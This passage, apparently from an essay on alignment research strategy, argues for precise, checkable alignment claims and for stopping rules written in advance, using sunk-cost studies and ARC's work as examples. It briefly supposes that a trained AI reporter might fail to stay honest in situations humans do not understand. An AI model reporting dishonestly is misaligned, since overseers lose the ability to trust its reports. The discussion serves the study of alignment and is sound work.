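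Such a search also needs a claim precise enough that people can recognize a counterexample. Some alignment claims are, such as ARC's no-coincidence conjecture and the theorems about which arguments AI debate can verify. An AI can look for a circuit or an argument that violates them, and a computer may be able to check the answer. But the claim that a trained reporter will stay honest in a situation no human understands is not yet precise enough. An AI could produce thousands of stories about how the reporter might fail, and people would still have to decide which are plausible. If they accepted none, the reporter might be safe, the AI might have missed the problem, or the people might not have understood the stories. Turning a vague assumption into a checkable claim is therefore more valuable now than when any search would have taken years.

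### A stopping rule written in advance

Feyerabend's question, why not wait a little longer, is easier to answer before researchers have invested more years and have new results to defend. A written stopping rule should contain at least:

- A target that an outsider could check, such as an estimator that beats random sampling on a trained network.
- A date and a budget, including a budget for AI searches for both a solution and a counterexample.
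- The results that would end the work early, such as an attack that covers every remaining version of the method.
- The results that would justify an extension, and how long it would last. Blocking one more counterexample with a patch should not be enough.
- The person who decides, and what happens next. The team might shrink to two people, for example, and record what new discovery would make the problem worth reopening.

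Someone outside the project should help decide how long to continue, though sunk costs can influence outsiders too. When Arkes and Blumer described the unfinished plane as another company's, 37 of 58 students (64%) still wanted to complete it, compared with 85% of those who imagined running the company themselves. Roth and colleagues also suggest making managers justify their decisions to others, or dividing responsibility among several people. At the start, the team should also write down its estimated chance of success, so that it can't quietly raise the estimate later.

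The tiny AlgoZoo networks would be a natural target for ARC. It might decide that if nobody has fully explained one by the end of 2027, most of the staff will move to other work, unless they have a method that beats sampling on several trained networks. Winer has already named continued failure on toy examples as a red flag, and a rule would add a date and a consequence. The date should allow enough time for a fair attempt but still come before developers have to choose a safety method.

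Even a sensible rule will sometimes stop a project that would have succeeded. In 2017 cryptographers might reasonably have agreed to give up on program obfuscation if they could not get below degree 3 within two years, and they would have stopped a year before the solution. Applying the rule to most of the researchers and leaving a few on the problem would have reduced that risk while using only a modest amount of research time.
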